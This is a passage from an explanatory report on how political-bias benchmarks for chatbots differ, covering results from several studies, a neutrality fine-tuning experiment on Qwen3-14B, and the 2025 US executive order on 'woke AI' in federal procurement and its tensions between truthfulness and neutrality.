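| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The second measure has a misleading name, because it reflects how helpful a model is overall, not whether it helps both sides equally. The judge scores each response separately and the researchers average the scores, so a model that fully helped the left and refused the right could get about 50%, the same as one that half helped both. The first measure compares the two sides, but its totals don't show which side a model favoured.

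The first measure, like any test with mirrored pairs, also depends on how well the pairs match. An accurate critic might be harsher about one of two presidents because their records differ. Phan and colleagues infer bias from the pattern across many pairs, which is more convincing than any single comparison, but only if the pairs are fair on average.

They also ran Anthropic's published test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, close to the earlier results for those companies. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, although Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's own run. The grader and perhaps the system prompt had changed as well as the model, so the new model may not explain the whole drop. Versions of Grok also have both the best and the worst sentiment scores in the table. A neutrality score therefore applies to one version of a model in one configuration, and a buyer shouldn't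 assume that it holds for another.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For each topic, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the training rewarded useful answers that fell midway between them. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and the score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. The second result matters more because the training didn't use that test. It also shows that a developer can improve a neutrality score with little training. The researchers acknowledge that if the two sample answers are lopsided, the model will learn a slanted midpoint, and that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

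Instructions alone worked less well. Anthropic's public even-handedness prompt made Claude's language more consistent but its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

### Sweden and Denmark

All of these tests use American politics, but Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models before Sweden's election in September. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each request. The models produced 148,302 texts in response. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged how far each text supported the proposal. People had not finished checking those judgements when the paper appeared.

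The team scored each model's average position from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) and compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most of the models are near the middle of Swedish politics.

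The distance measure can't fully support that conclusion. Parties can score only −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, while a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score zero on every proposal. The model would be 1 point from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed with every proposal and 2 points from a party that strongly agreed or disagreed, so it would look closer to the milder party without sharing any of its views. For 77 of the 107 proposals, most of the texts OpenAI's model wrote were balanced, so its distances probably reflect how firmly each party answered as much as what the party believes.

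The results for single issues are more informative. Grok's answers opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), while the other five models averaged +0.83. Its answers also supported repealing Sweden's gender recognition law much more strongly than theirs did (+1.92 against +0.79). One proposal was progressive and the other conservative, so a tendency to agree with whatever it is asked to write about can't explain both results. Grok's answers were also tougher on migration and crime than the other models' answers.

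Researchers at Copenhagen reached a less reassuring conclusion when they tested several models on a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) quotes the lead author, Stephanie Brandl, as saying that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. A chatbot could write balanced speeches on a hundred issues and still name a party when someone insists on an answer.

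### Why the tests disagree

The tests measure different behaviour and have different ideas of a good answer.

| Test | What the model does | Who judges | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps each side with the same task | Claude | Equal help |
| OpenAI | Answers calm and angry questions | GPT-5 | No opinions, one-sidedness or needless refusals |
| Stanford and Dartmouth | Answers policy questions | The public | No visible slant |
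| Washington Post | Answers in 30 words | A reporter | Arguments from both sides |
| Phan and colleagues | Argues for and against paired subjects | GPT-5.5 | The same tone and effort |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writes about policy proposals | Gemini | No party clearly closest |

Gab's chatbot, Arya, looked conservative in one evaluation and left-leaning in another. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles. When Brookings gave Arya two political quizzes, it chose conservative answers to almost every question. In the Post's test, where it had to write its own answers, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The versions tested may have differed, but a model could also choose conservative answers on a quiz and still write left-leaning arguments. The two quizzes also gave different results for Grok. One showed a clear move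 to the right since earlier tests, while the other placed it among "establishment liberals".

Refusals can count for or against a model, depending on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer Brookings' quizzes, which ask for personal opinions that OpenAI's test would penalise a model for giving. But Claude refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, which mostly asks for help with a task. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how willing the model is to discuss politics.

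The choice of topics also affects the average score. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages and found that 14.5% of pairs of responses weren't even-handed. All 11 models did worst on the same three topics, so benchmark designers could raise every model's score by leaving those out. The language of the prompt had a smaller effect, which varied by topic.

Some of these tests don't report which side a model favours. Among the American tests that do, the Stanford and Dartmouth study, the Post's test and Brookings' quizzes all found that mainstream models lean left more often than right. The size of the lean varies widely with the model and the method.

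### The executive order's two principles

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It says the government shouldn't buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and it sets two conditions.

The first requirement is truth-seeking. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second requirement is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

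The exception in the last phrase lets a model write a conservative speech for a user who asks for one, and it gives developers a defence if they openly state a model's leanings. The ban covers only deliberate choices, so a left lean that a model picked up from its training text, as may have happened in the MIT experiment on truth-trained reward models, wouldn't obviously break it.

### What vendors must show

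Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order. The White House budget office issued guidance that December. A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, help for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, but under the order, they should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) where they can.

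The guidance doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score. The agency that buys the model decides whether the evidence is good enough. If the agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in time, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, followed with a contract clause, and the Pentagon with a memo.

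This leaves a lot to individual officials. A vendor selling GPT-5.5 could present Anthropic's test, on which it scored 90%, while a critic could point to the Post's, on which the same model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The two principles give officials no rule for choosing between the tests. The vendor usually decides what to submit, and will presumably pick the test on which its model does best.

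### Where truth and neutrality conflict

The two principles usually require the same thing, since a model that distorts facts to help a party violates both. They conflict when an accurate answer helps one side.

Suppose an agency tests a model on 100 pairs of opposing requests, and on 20 of them the evidence clearly favours one side. A truthful model will give unequal support on those 20 and could score as low as 80% for even-handedness. A model that invents a respectable case for the weaker side could score 100%, so an official who looked only at the scores would buy the less truthful model.

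The order's definitions create a second conflict. Brookings points out that they list "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the ideas to keep out. If a Labor Department analyst asks whether employers treat identical job applications differently when the applicant's name sounds Black, a truthful answer has to report the field experiments, many of which have found that they do. If the answer adds that unconscious bias may be one cause, officials could disagree about whether it is an accurate summary of the research or forbidden dogma. A cautious vendor might train its model to leave the subject out, which would violate the first principle to avoid the risk of violating the second.

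An answer could often satisfy both by reporting the measured gap as fact and the explanations for it as disputed. But the vendor and the official would have to agree on what is fact and what is interpretation, and the order provides no method for deciding.

The rule's examples are also all concepts that conservatives criticise, and it lists no right-wing dogmas. The phrase "neutral, nonpartisan" is broad enough to cover those too, so a fair official could apply the rule evenly. But vendors can infer from the examples which mistakes are likely to get them into trouble.

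### Whether the government should set the standard

The best argument for the order is that the government is acting as a customer. Agencies already specify what they want from trucks and software, and taxpayers of both parties have a reasonable interest in not paying for a tool that favors one party. The order doesn't require companies to change what they sell to the public. A public standard could also be better than the current arrangement, in which developers write their own tests and often use their own models as graders. Brookings criticizes the order but also wants a shared standard with outside evaluation.

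The main argument against the order is that the government is a party to many of the disputes. Officials who answer to a president would judge whether a model is neutral about that president's claims, for instance on elections or tariffs. A later administration could keep the order's structure and replace its list of dogmas. Because the terms are vague and losing a contract is expensive, vendors may go further than the rules require. They may also apply the changes to the models everyone uses if separate versions cost too much. The FTC's conditions on advertisers' use of NewsGuard show that this administration has been willing to use other powers against ratings it considers biased.

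There is little evidence so far that the order has moved public chatbots to the right. Brookings found no such shift in mainstream models in late 2025, except in Grok, whose owner had reasons other than the order for changing it. The Post still found a left lean in most models eleven months after the order. Neither test would detect whether a model had become more reluctant to mention particular findings, which is the kind of caution the order seems most likely to produce.

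The disclosure requirements are easier to defend than the ban on dogmas. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom the Post interviewed, wants companies to explain the values behind their chatbots so that people know what they are using. Publishing system prompts, test questions and full results would help, without requiring an official to decide what is true. Democrats and Republicans could check the same records, and neither would have much reason to change the rule after winning an election.
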